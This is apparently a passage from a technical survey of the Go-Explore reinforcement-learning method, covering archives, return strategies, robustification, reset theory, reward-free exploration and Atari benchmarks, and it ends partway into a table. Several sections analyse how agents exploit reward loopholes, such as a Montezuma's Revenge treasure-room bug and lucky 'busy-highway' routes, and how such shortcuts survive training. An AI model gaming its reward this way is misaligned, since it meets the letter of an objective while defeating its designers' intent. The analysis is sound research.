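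Part of the memory problem arose because the 2019 program stored a complete copy of the actions in each archive entry. If the agent reached cell B from cell A, the entry for B repeated the whole path to A. Storing only the actions from A to B, with a link back to A, would avoid the repetition. The time needed to choose a cell also grew in proportion to the size of the archive, although faster methods exist. A more basic problem is that the representation puts no practical limit on the number of cells, since 88 pixels with eight levels each allow about 10^79 different pictures.

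### Learned replacements for hand-made cells

Several researchers have tried to learn state groupings from the agent's experience. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Time-Myopic Go-Explore*, argue that shrunken images can make unrelated situations compete for one archive entry. They suspect this is why only 57 of 100 runs in the 2019 experiments got past the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. They did not test this directly, and the runs may have been too short, since the agent was still finding new cells at a steady rate when they ended.

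Their method measures similarity in time. A neural network takes two observations and predicts how many steps the agent needs to get from the first to the second, up to a limit of 20 or 25. The direction matters, because jumping off a cliff is quicker than climbing back up. The algorithm adds a new state only if its predicted distance from every stored state exceeds a threshold. In one example, the threshold is 13 steps, and the new state is about 8, 15, 12.6 and 19 steps from the four stored states. The algorithm rejects it because the first and third distances are below the threshold.

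The archive never replaces or removes an entry. Höftmann and colleagues say this solves detachment entirely, but it does so only for states that enter the archive. If the network wrongly estimates that a new state is close to an archived one, the algorithm rejects the new state. Shrinking images can cause a similar error, where two different rooms are treated as the same one.

The learned archive was much smaller. When the agent reached 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the archive held an average of 566 or 248 states, depending on the settings, compared with 2,839 cells for the original method. After a million frames, the new method was ahead of the original in Gravitar but well behind in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. Höftmann and colleagues conclude that it can't compete with the original in how much experience it needs. The new method also has to compare each new state with every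 stored one, so it slows down as the archive grows.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa dispense with cells altogether. Their method, Latent Go-Explore, turns each observation into a point in a learned space and estimates how crowded the space is around that point. It then ranks the states from the least crowded to the most and chooses the state with rank R with probability

p(1 − p)^(R−1),

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.1, the most isolated state has a 10% chance, the next 9% and the one after that 8.1%. Since only the order matters, the method tolerates errors in the estimates of crowding.

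In tests without task reward, this method covered almost all of a maze and clearly outperformed a Go-Explore variant with a tuned grid. It also explored much more with the robot arm. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, its lead was slight and was measured over three runs per game. In Montezuma's Revenge, it visited far fewer cells than the full version of Go-Explore, which restores saved states and uses domain knowledge.

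Learning the representation still required design choices. Gallouédec and Dellandréa used a different learning method for each kind of environment, picking whichever worked best. They trained a network to predict the next state in the maze, to infer the agent's action for the robot arm, and to compress and reconstruct the image in the Atari games.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa also criticise the preference for short paths. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the quickest way to the bottom of the left-hand ladder is to jump off a ledge, which kills the character, while the safe route is longer. They argue that an agent that always takes the shortest path will most likely never reach the first key. This can't be true of every version, since Go-Explore did collect the key and often finished the level, but a shorter path to a cell may still make later progress harder.

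### Older methods behind the archive

Keeping a record of known states and exploring outwards from them goes back at least to E³, an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. E³ treats each state separately, which Kearns and Singh noted does not work in problems with very many states. Ecoffet and colleagues regard Go-Explore as a similar algorithm that groups states into cells to make such problems manageable.

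The other source of these methods is evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps some of the results. Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, keeps candidates whose behaviour is new, whether or not they bring the goal closer. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) explains that the method measures novelty by comparing each candidate with the current population and with an archive of earlier ones.

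MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, adds competition between solutions that behave similarly. The user chooses some features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm randomly changes a copy of a stored solution, runs the new version and finds the grid cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new version if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A poor solution can survive if nothing better occupies its cell, and it may later lead to a good one in another cell.

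Lehman, Stanley and Clune also co-wrote Go-Explore, which keeps the grid and competition of MAP-Elites but stores states of the environment instead of policies. MAP-Elites has to run each changed policy from the start, whereas Go-Explore continues from a stored state, so a new attempt doesn't risk the progress already made.

### Competition by recorded score

MAP-Elites requires the user to supply a measure of which solution is better. Go-Explore compares trajectories first by the score so far, then by path length. Neither number reflects how the agent earned its points, so if two trajectories lead to the same cell and one scores higher because of a bug, Go-Explore keeps that one.

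The 2019 version could reinforce this preference through its selection rule. Whenever a better trajectory replaced an entry, the algorithm reset the count of how often it had chosen the cell. Ecoffet and colleagues did this because a new way into a cell may be a better starting point, but for a cell that had already been chosen many times, the reset raised the weight from about 1 to more than 4. A bug in Montezuma's Revenge lets the agent score unlimited points by staying in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. When collecting another gem brings the agent back to a stored cell with a higher score, the algorithm replaces the entry and becomes more likely to choose that cell again.

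The learned versions differ in whether a state's score affects its selection. Time-Myopic Go-Explore never replaces an entry, but it multiplies each state's selection weight by a factor that rises with its score, so high-scoring states still get more exploration however the agent earned the points. Latent Go-Explore selects states only by how isolated they are, so a high score gives a state no advantage, although the agent can still discover and store states that it reached through a bug.

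## How the agent returns to a stored state

Once Go-Explore has chosen a cell, the agent has to return to it before exploring further. The program can load a saved simulator state, the agent can repeat the stored actions, or a neural network can steer the agent to the cell. Loading a saved state is by far the fastest, but it needs a simulator, and it can fill the archive with routes that worked only by luck.

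### Restoring a saved state

Loading the copy saved in the archive takes no game steps, however far the cell is from the start. This works only in software, since a real robot can't be returned to the moment before it dropped a cup.

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues calculated how many frames this saved. Without domain knowledge, the runs that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took 640 million frames on average. They would have taken about 33 billion, roughly 50 times as many, if the agent had replayed the route to each cell. The saving grows as the routes get longer. With domain knowledge, replaying would have taken about 26 times as many frames to finish the first level and about 260 times as many to finish the eleventh, which only 12% of the runs completed.

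The Go program AlphaGo and its successors also return to earlier positions, both during training and while they play. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, count these programs among the successes of this approach.

Restoring a state is especially easy for a language model that only writes text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so a training program can return to the middle of a solution by feeding the model that text again. The program can then sample many continuations and measure how often they reach a correct answer. Comparing this rate before and after a step shows whether the step helped. If the model also edits files or runs programs, the training program has to save the state of the computer too.

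### Replaying the stored actions

In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same state. The archive then only has to store the list of actions, and the simulator doesn't need a save function. But the agent has to replay the whole route each time it returns.

Replaying the actions of a long route rarely works if the environment is even a little random. Suppose a route requires the agent to change its action at exactly the right frame 20 times. If each change is late with 25% probability, as with sticky actions, all 20 happen on time with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. In *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) tested replaying stored actions in Atari games with randomness. The agent ran into obstacles and did worse than with the other methods they tested. Replaying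 also failed in a small maze where the agent started each episode from a different place.

### Returning with a goal-conditioned policy

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current observation and a goal as input. It reacts to what happens on the way, so it can recover from a late jump. It therefore doesn't need a deterministic environment or a save function. But the program has to train the policy, and the agent has to play every step of the route. The policy also can't return to a state that depends on chance. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably gives a player two aces.

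In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues built policy-based Go-Explore, which uses PPO during exploration to train a policy that returns to stored states. In early tests, they gave the network only the target cell, and it performed poorly, presumably because the goal was too far away. So they turned the stored trajectory into a series of nearby subgoals.

The program first merges consecutive repetitions of the same cell, so time spent standing still doesn't matter. It then gives the network the next cell on the route as its goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each subgoal and 3 for the last cell, plus the game's own reward, limited to between −2 and 2 per step.

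The agent doesn't have to follow the route exactly, because reaching any of the next ten cells counts. If its goal is cell 5 and it arrives in cell 9, it earns 1 point and its next goal is cell 10. It can no longer earn anything for cells 5 to 8, so this rule allows for detours more than it encourages skipping ahead. If the same cell appears more than once among the next ten, the agent continues from its last appearance, which lets it skip small loops in the route.

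At first, the agent rarely gets past a difficult obstacle. To learn as much as possible from the few successes, 16 of the 256 parallel copies of the agent replay stored trajectories instead of playing. This is self-imitation learning, and the main part of its training loss is

−log π(a | s, g) · max(0, R − V(s, g)).

Here, a is the stored action, s is the state, g is the goal, R is the discounted reward that followed, and V is the network's estimate of that reward. Reducing the loss makes the stored action more likely, but only if R is greater than V.

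### More randomness when the agent is stuck

A policy that has become confident in the wrong action may never reach its next subgoal. More randomness would help, but applying it along the whole route would cause derailment. Policy-based Go-Explore therefore adds extra randomness only when the agent takes too long. The network gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by

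e = 1 + (0.01 · max(0, t − T))²,

where t is the number of steps since the agent last reached a subgoal. On the way to a stored cell, T is the number of steps that the stored trajectory took over the same stretch. The agent therefore gets as much time as it needed before, and randomness rises only after that.

For example, suppose there are two actions and the network gives one of them a probability of 99%. When the agent is 100 steps late, e is 2 and the probability falls to 91%. At 200 steps it is 71%, and at 1,000 steps the two actions are almost equally likely. The program then ends the episode, since the agent may be stuck. Training also includes a small, constant incentive for varied actions, so the agent still explores a little while returning.

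### Exploring with the policy

When the agent reaches its cell, the program chooses with equal probability between random actions and the policy. If it chooses the policy, it gives the policy a series of new goals. About a third of the time, the goal is a neighboring cell that may not be in the archive yet, and otherwise it is a stored cell. The program picks another goal when the agent reaches the current one or after 100 steps.

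In both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent found about four times as many cells by exploring with its policy as by taking random actions. The two methods did equally well at the start of training, but the policy did better as the network learned to move around. An agent that has learned to cross one kind of obstacle doesn't have to rediscover the skill by chance at the next one. The agent also found about twice as many new cells while returning to stored cells as it did by taking random actions after arriving.

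These experiments used cells made from domain knowledge. The program needs that knowledge to identify which positions are next to each other, so that it can propose a neighbouring cell as a goal. Shrunken images don't provide this information, so the result may not carry over to cells made from them.

### An independent version of the same idea

Guo and colleagues independently developed a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). It also stores routes to many different states, favours rarely visited states and rewards the agent for following a route in roughly the stored order. The agent receives 0.1 for each match with the stored route, and the game's own reward counts only at the steps where a match occurs.

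The DTSIL network is designed to take the whole route as input and uses attention to find the currently relevant part. In policy-based Go-Explore, the network receives only the next subgoal. Ecoffet and colleagues note that most routes were too long for DTSIL's network, which received them in short pieces, so this difference may be smaller in practice. DTSIL also gradually shifts from visiting rare states to repeating its highest-scoring routes, while policy-based Go-Explore keeps exploring throughout training.

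Guo and colleagues compared DTSIL with PPO plus a count-based bonus, and gave both methods the agent's position in the game. After 3.2 billion frames, DTSIL averaged 22,616 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 in Pitfall, while PPO with the bonus averaged 12,338 and 0. DTSIL used the same kind of bonus in these games, so the bonus can't explain the difference. This is some evidence, from a second team, that remembering routes and returning along them helps. But DTSIL also imitates its own successes and gets frequent rewards along the way, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

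After the same number of frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored roughly 18,000 points more than DTSIL in Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 more in Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of this lead comes from exploring with the policy and raising randomness when the agent is stuck, though they didn't test either separately. They also say DTSIL had the easier task because its games had no sticky actions, but Guo and colleagues say the DTSIL experiments did use sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the DTSIL paper under a different title, so they may be describing an earlier version of the experiments.

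DTSIL includes the total of all positive rewards in its description of a state. This distinguishes an agent that has collected a treasure from one that hasn't. However, a loophole that repeatedly gives positive reward would also produce a new state each time, which the algorithm would treat as a discovery.

### The busy-highway problem

Restoring saved states can make a route look much safer than it is. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the busy-highway problem. A robot has to cross a busy road. It can walk through the traffic, which no policy can do reliably, or take a bridge, which is safe but further.

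Suppose a robot has to cross a five-lane road and gets across each lane by luck one time in ten. If the program saves the robot's position after every lane and always continues from the furthest saved position, the robot needs about ten tries per lane, or 50 in all. Without saved positions, it has to cross all five lanes in a row, which happens once in 100,000 tries.

The route through the traffic ends in the same cell as the route over the bridge. It has the same score and fewer steps, so it replaces the safe route in the archive, and the stored route to any cell the robot discovers from there also includes the dangerous crossing. The next phase, robustification, then trains a policy on a route that no policy can follow reliably.

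The flaw is in the environment, not the reward. In the simulator, where the traffic is identical every time, walking is better than taking the bridge, but on a real road it is much worse.

An agent that returns by policy meets different traffic each time and has to cross the first lanes again before it can attempt the later ones, so it is much more likely to learn the way over the bridge. But about ten in a million attempts to cross the traffic would still succeed by luck, and under the usual replacement rule, one success is enough to overwrite the safe route. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest recording how often the policy reaches each cell and keeping the old route until the new one is reliable. They didn't test this, because Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall didn't require it.

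Versions that restore saved states also have possible remedies. The program could pass many different trajectories to the training stage, so that training can fall back on the bridge if the road proves impossible. It could also repeat the exploration with different random events to see which routes keep working. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues warned that if too many of the stored trajectories depend on luck, learning from them might be slower than starting from scratch. How often this happens in practice is an open question, but it wasn't a major obstacle in their Atari and robot experiments.

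All these measures target routes that work only occasionally. They wouldn't remove a bug that the agent can trigger every time, because a policy can learn to return to it as reliably as to any other part of the game.

### What theory proves about resets

Theorists study how many episodes an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and whether resets reduce that number. Mhammedi and colleagues consider an agent that can reset to any state it has already seen, as Go-Explore does when it restores a saved state. Under two assumptions, they prove that the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

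The first is that the algorithm starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. A value function predicts the total future reward for each action in each state. The second is that the environment has low coverability. This means that at each step, some fixed distribution over states and actions covers everything the agent could do, in the sense that no policy reaches any state and action more than C times as often as the distribution does. The number of episodes is then at most on the order of

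H⁵ · C² · log(N/δ) / ε⁴,

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of candidate value functions, ε is the allowed shortfall in reward and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this bound by about 32. In the corridor example, adding a single step doubles the expected number of random tries.

Resets help the algorithm estimate the average outcome of an action, because the agent can repeat the action from the same state and average the results. Without resets, an agent in a large environment may see each state only once, so it can't tell a good action from a lucky outcome. Earlier algorithms without resets needed stronger assumptions about the candidate value functions. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can achieve their result without resets.

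The result also applies to a version of the noisy-television problem in which a small hidden state that the agent controls is mixed with background noise that it can't affect. The number of episodes needed depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of possible images, provided that the agent can in principle work out the hidden state from the image and the algorithm's candidate methods for doing so include a correct one.

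This algorithm would take far too much computation to run in practice, so Mhammedi and colleagues offer a second one, RVFS, which is more efficient but needs stronger assumptions. Like Go-Explore, RVFS keeps a collection of places to return to. It plays forward from these places and checks whether its value estimates still hold. Where they don't, it adds the new place to the collection and learns the values again. In effect, it returns to places where its predictions were wrong, while Go-Explore favours places it has rarely visited.

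### Limits on what resets can do

Resets help an algorithm much less if it chooses directly among a given set of policies and has no candidate value functions. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that such an algorithm can't learn efficiently in general, even if it can reset to any state it has seen and the set includes the best policy.

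Krishnamurthy and colleagues also study a second kind of reset, in which someone supplies a broad mix of starting states and the algorithm can begin episodes from a random one. This alone isn't enough for efficient learning either when the set of policies may lack the best one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example where the mix includes decoy states that the agent could never reach in a normal episode. The decoys look like real states but reverse the final reward, so from a random starting state, every fixed sequence of actions does no better than a coin toss. If the algorithm could also return to the same state and try another action, it could tell the decoys from the real states, working backwards from the last step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that having both kinds of reset makes efficient learning possible in environments with few hidden states, if the mix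 covers every possible next state well enough.

They left open whether a supplied mix is enough when the set of policies does include the best one. Li (2026) answered this in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, with results obtained using the language model GPT 5.6 Pro. Even if the mix covers everything that any policy can reach, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Under the stronger condition that the mix covers every possible next state after every action, the number grows exponentially only in the square root of the length.

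That is a large improvement in theory, but it can still be far too slow. Li's upper bound includes the factor (A·C)^(2√H), where A is the number of actions and C now measures how well the mix covers the possible next states. With A = 2, C = 2 and H = 100 steps, this factor alone is about a trillion.

These are worst-case results, and Go-Explore can do better in games where states are easy to group. In the example Li uses to prove exponential growth, each step has only four hidden situations, but each can produce so many different observations that the agent almost never sees the same observation twice. The problem would be small and fairly easy for an algorithm that knew which observations belonged together. Go-Explore tries to group them this way using cells.

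## How a policy is learned from what exploration found

When Go-Explore returns to cells by loading saved states, its exploration phase produces action sequences, each of which earned a high score once in a game without randomness. Robustification turns these sequences into a policy that still succeeds when the game includes randomness. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the stored trajectories as a guide to where the rewards are.

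### Why a stored trajectory is not a policy

Replaying a stored list of actions rarely works in a random game, because the list might contain a jump at step 412 regardless of what is on the screen. A policy can instead learn to jump when the rolling skull comes close.

Researchers add randomness to Atari games in two main ways. With random no-ops, the agent must do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start, so enemies and hazards are in different positions when it first moves. A single memorised sequence no longer works reliably, but there are only 31 possible starts and the rest of the game stays deterministic. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game by sometimes delaying the agent's actions. If timing matters at just 20 points in a trajectory, there are about a million combinations of on-time and late actions, far too many to memorise. Ecoffet and colleagues tested their policies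 with both kinds of randomness.

### The backward algorithm

For robustification, Go-Explore uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn Montezuma's Revenge from one recorded human game. The recording is the demonstration. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start the agent from a saved state near the end of the demonstration.
2. Let it play from there, and train it with PPO on the game's reward.
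3. Count a try as a success if it scores at least as much as the demonstration did from that point on.
4. When at least 20% of tries succeed, move the starting point slightly earlier.
5. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

For example, an agent learning to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge starts one jump away from the key. Once it can make the jump, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the normal starting position.

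Each stage is fairly easy because the agent has already learned most of what follows. In the 30-step corridor, it would start one step from the reward, then two, and so on. Suppose one success is enough to learn a step. With k steps to go, the agent makes on average one wrong try, which takes one action, and then a correct try, which takes k. The whole corridor takes 495 actions, compared with about two billion for an agent that always starts at the entrance and acts at random. The number of actions grows only with the square of the corridor's length.

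Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration was of little use unless the starting point moved back gradually. On hard games, moving the starting point only after enough successes, rather than on a fixed schedule, was also crucial. Their network has a memory of recent frames, so before each try the program plays the preceding stretch of the demonstration to fill that memory, and leaves this stretch out of the training data.

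Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, too long for Salimans and Chen to repeat it and see how reliable the method was. It also required careful tuning, because the agent has to act randomly enough to keep finding improvements but not so randomly that its mistakes keep it from getting through the whole game. Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for all of Gravitar or Pitfall.

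Their agent had trained in the deterministic game, where the only randomness came from its own choice of actions. Random no-ops hardly affected it, and most runs still matched the demonstration's score. But with sticky actions it averaged only about 10,000 points, compared with 74,500 without them. Ecoffet and colleagues added both no-ops and sticky actions during training so that their own agent would learn to recover from late actions.

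### One demonstration or ten

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues used exploration without domain knowledge to find trajectories that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, then applied the backward algorithm to those trajectories to learn a policy. Only 40% of attempts succeeded with one trajectory as the demonstration, but all five runs succeeded with ten.

In the version with ten demonstrations, each attempt starts from a point in a randomly chosen demonstration. The program tracks a separate starting point for each demonstration, and the run succeeds once the agent can match any one demonstration from the beginning of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues also lowered the success threshold from 20% to 10%.

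Five runs is a small sample, but if the success rate had still been 40%, all five would have succeeded only about 1% of the time. The agent may still not have learned anything from combining the demonstrations. If each had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 99.4% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent succeeded for this reason or because it learned from several examples at once.

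Using ten demonstrations is practical because Go-Explore can produce more by running again. Salimans and Chen had to record theirs by hand, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes.

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues took all ten demonstrations for the simulated robot arm from a single exploration run. They started with the shortest successful trajectory and repeatedly added the one least like those already chosen. In some trajectories the arm threw the object onto the shelf, while in others it put the object down gently. Robustification succeeded in 198 of 200 runs. During training, the agent had to continue for up to 54 steps after placing the object and lost a point if it took the object off the shelf again, so placing it there briefly wasn't enough.

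### The cost of robustification and its failures in Pitfall

In the 2019 experiment, an exploration run took 1.2 billion game frames, or 27 hours on one 22-core machine. A robustification run, the second phase, took about 4.35 billion frames, or 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. Ecoffet and colleagues were surprised that robustification took more computation.

However, this comparison is between single runs. Each robustification run used demonstrations from ten exploration runs that had finished the first level, and only 57% of exploration runs finished it. Producing ten demonstrations therefore takes about 18 exploration runs, or 21 billion frames. By this count, exploration used more frames than robustification, although each frame took less computation because exploration trained no network.

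Long trajectories caused more trouble. In Pitfall, exploration with domain knowledge produced trajectories of 18,000 steps, and all five attempts to robustify one of them failed. The game's look-alike rooms also caused difficulty, because the agent has to cross some of them in opposite directions, so it must remember where it has been. The backward algorithm makes this hard to learn because it starts the agent in the middle of the game without showing it the earlier rooms. Robustification worked when Ecoffet and colleagues cut the trajectories to at most 9,000 steps and used four per run. They didn't try using several full-length trajectories together.

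Pitfall also required a change to the reward. Atari training programs often clip every reward to between −1 and 1. A treasure in Pitfall is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points and a small mistake can lose the agent a single point, but clipping makes them equal in size, so the agent learns mainly to avoid mistakes, which are far more common. Multiplying all rewards by 0.001 instead preserved their relative size. The 2021 version calculates a multiplier for each game from the rewards in the demonstrations, which is possible only because exploration has already found those rewards.

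### How a policy can outscore its demonstrations

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues compared the two phases on 11 difficult Atari games. In seven of them, the robustified policies scored higher on average than the exploration phase, even though the policies faced random conditions.

The backward algorithm trains the agent to earn reward rather than copy the demonstration. Because PPO discounts later rewards, it also favours faster routes. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 200-step detour into a dead end makes every later reward worth 18% less, so the agent has an incentive to skip it. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained collected more diamonds than their demonstration had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about.

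Another reason is that each policy learned from ten demonstrations and could follow the best one, while the exploration score is an average over separate runs. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from selecting the best demonstration.

Policies can also apply what they have learned to new parts of a game. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies on trajectories covering three levels of Montezuma's Revenge, and the policies completed about 50 levels on average. This was possible because all later levels are nearly identical to the third.

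Robustification doesn't always improve the score. In Gravitar, the average fell from 13,385 to 7,588, and in Venture from 3,074 to 2,281.

The 2021 version partly copies the demonstration because it adds the self-imitation loss that policy-based Go-Explore also uses. But this loss stops training the policy to copy once the policy's expected return exceeds the demonstration's.

### Which shortcuts survive robustification

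Training on reward in a random environment tends to eliminate behaviour that worked only by luck. In the busy-highway example, the robot gets across each lane 10% of the time, so it would barely reach the 10% threshold when starting from the last lane. Starting one lane earlier, it would succeed only 1% of the time, so the starting point would stop moving back.

If the agent can trigger a bug every time, the learned policy still exploits it. Training may even strengthen this behaviour, since PPO favours quicker ways of earning the same reward.

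Randomness doesn't eliminate every unreliable shortcut, because the policy maximises average reward. Suppose the intended route always works, and a shortcut earns 20 times as much reward when it works and nothing when it fails. The shortcut earns more on average if it works more than 5% of the time.

The backward algorithm can also favour shortcuts because of how it defines success. Suppose a demonstration earned 60,000 points with the help of a bug, and the agent earns 30,000 by playing as intended. The algorithm counts this as a failure and doesn't move the starting point. It also ends an attempt early if the agent's score falls below the demonstration's score from 50 steps earlier. To succeed, the agent has to learn to exploit the bug or find another way to score as many points.

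If some of the ten demonstrations don't use the bug, a run can succeed by matching one of those. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested several saved versions of each network and kept the one with the highest score, which would again favour the bug. They didn't test whether the treasure-room bug survives robustification, because they first removed the trajectories that used it.

### GEP-PG and the replay buffer

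Go-Explore uses the score during exploration to decide which trajectory to keep for each cell. Other methods explore without using the reward. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) combines a goal exploration process, which looks for varied behaviour, with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint.

The goal exploration process begins by running a few policies with random parameters. It records each policy's outcome as a short list of features the designers chose, such as average speed. It then picks a random outcome as a goal, finds the stored policy that came closest to it, changes that policy's parameters slightly and runs the new version. It stores the result even if the new policy misses the goal, because the outcome may be useful for another goal. The process also records the task's reward at every step but doesn't use it to guide exploration.

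In the second stage, the program loads all the recorded steps into DDPG's replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DDPG learns. DDPG then trains a new policy on these steps and on further steps that it collects itself. PPO can't learn from such a buffer because it needs data from its current policy.

Colas and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. It earns 100 points at the top but receives a small penalty whenever it accelerates, so until it has reached the top, standing still looks best. Goal exploration reached the top after about 3,900 steps on average, usually while its policies were still random. DDPG reached it within 50,000 steps in only 22% or 42% of trials, depending on the type of random noise. The deceptive reward made DDPG worse than random search. However, goal exploration alone did better than the full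 two-stage method on this task.

The two-stage method did best on the other task, in which a simulated two-legged body must run fast. Its best policies averaged 6,118 points, compared with 5,445 for DDPG and 2,140 for goal exploration alone, and its results varied about half as much between runs as DDPG's. But this task rewards speed at every step, so the result is weak evidence about sparse rewards. Also, although exploration ignored the reward, the designers had defined its outcomes by average speed and lowest head position. It therefore tried out different speeds, and speed accounts for most of the reward.

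### Exploration before anyone has chosen a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* how much an agent has to explore if nobody has chosen a reward yet. In the exploration phase, the agent plays episodes and records only states and actions. In the planning phase, someone supplies a reward function, and the algorithm has to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, without further play. With high probability, the guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if someone designs each new one after seeing the earlier results.

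For every state and time step, the algorithm creates a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, and it trains policies to earn this reward. It then gathers data by repeatedly choosing one policy at random from the whole collection and running it. From these data it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and any standard planning method can use the estimates.

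Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't gather enough data about them. Jin and colleagues assume that the reward per step is at most 1, and show that the algorithm can then safely ignore these states. If no policy reaches a state with a probability above one in a million, that state can add at most 0.0001 to the expected return of a 100-step episode.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of episodes needed is at most on the order of

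H⁵ · S² · A / ε²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the reward is known in advance, about SAH²/ε² are enough. Leaving the reward open therefore multiplies the cost by at least S in the worst case. With 1,000 states, the agent may need 1,000 times as many episodes.

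*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) later extended this approach to environments that have too many states to list but whose behavior can be described by a limited number of features. For such environments, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves that learning is no harder when the reward is unknown during exploration. This is consistent with the extra factor of S because the two results compare worst cases over different sets of environments.

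*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) raises the minimum for fully reward-free exploration to about S²AH³/ε² episodes, which an existing algorithm already achieves. It also shows that if designers can narrow the unknown reward to a limited set of candidates beforehand, the main term is only SAH³/ε², which removes the extra factor of S when ε is small.

### What happens if the reward is wrong

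Reward-free exploration is useful partly because designers often get the reward wrong at first. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes that people often write rewards by hand to encourage some behaviour and may have to train an agent on several versions in turn. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who wants to check a system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

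The planning phase is a form of offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of data without further play. If the designers notice that the reward is wrong, they can replace it and plan again with the same data. The guarantee also applies to flawed rewards, so if a loophole gives more reward than the intended task, the algorithm will find a policy that gets nearly as much reward as the best use of the loophole.

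In offline learning, estimates may be wrong where the data are thin, and a planner may choose a route that looks good only because of such an error. Jin and colleagues keep these errors small by making sure the data cover every state that matters. Their proof requires a limited number of states, so it gives no useful guarantee for Atari games played from the screen.

In GEP-PG, a wrong reward affects only the second stage. If the correct reward depends only on what the program recorded, the designers can recalculate it for every recorded step. They can then run DDPG again, including its own interaction with the environment, without repeating the goal exploration.

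A wrong reward does more damage in Go-Explore because higher-scoring trajectories that use a loophole may replace those that did the task as intended before the designers notice. Removing the loophole from the reward doesn't bring the replaced trajectories back, so the agent may have to explore again. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that future versions could train on everything the agent did during exploration. If the program also kept the replaced trajectories, it could recalculate their rewards and train on them again.

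## Benchmark results and the dispute over how to read them

Go-Explore averaged about 44,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge in one experiment and 1.7 million in another. Most of the difference comes from the conditions, such as how much information about the game the designers gave the program. The 2019 scores in the table come from Ecoffet and colleagues, and the 2021 scores come from their later paper. Every policy faced both sticky actions and random no-ops in its final test.

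| Version | Domain knowledge | Return step | Randomness while exploring | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Frames of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No | Restores saved states | None | 43,763 | No reward found | 4.35 billion |
| 2019 | Yes | Restores saved states | None | 666,474 | 59,494 | 4.59 billion; 8.2 billion for Pitfall |
| 2021 | No | Restores saved states | None | 43,791 | 6,954 | 10 billion |
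| 2021 | Yes | Restores saved states | None | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | 10 billion; 15 billion for Pitfall |
| 2021, policy-based | Yes | Follows a policy | Sticky actions | 97,728 | 20,093 | 12 billion; 10 billion for Pitfall |

The figures in the first four rows exclude frames used in the exploration phase. For the 2021 version without domain knowledge, ten exploration runs of two billion frames each bring the total to 30 billion. The policy-based version explores and trains at the same time, so its figure is the total.

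The score on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, but the later version was more general. In 2019, the researchers searched for the best settings separately for each experiment, whereas the 2021 version adjusted its cells automatically and worked on many games.

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge are a poor measure of how much better one method explores than another, because an agent that can finish level 3 can keep scoring on the nearly identical levels that follow. In 2019, the demonstrations Go-Explore produced with domain knowledge stopped at the end of level 3 and scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points, but the policies trained on them averaged 666,474. The human demonstration that Salimans and Chen used scored 71,500 points without finishing level 3, and their agent reached only 74,500.

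### Eleven games and the comparison with Agent57

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues used no domain knowledge to train policies for eleven Atari games that were known for hard exploration or whose best published score was still below human level. Agent57, DeepMind's bonus-based agent from 2020, reached human level on all Atari games at about the same time.

| Game | Go-Explore | Agent57 | Average human |
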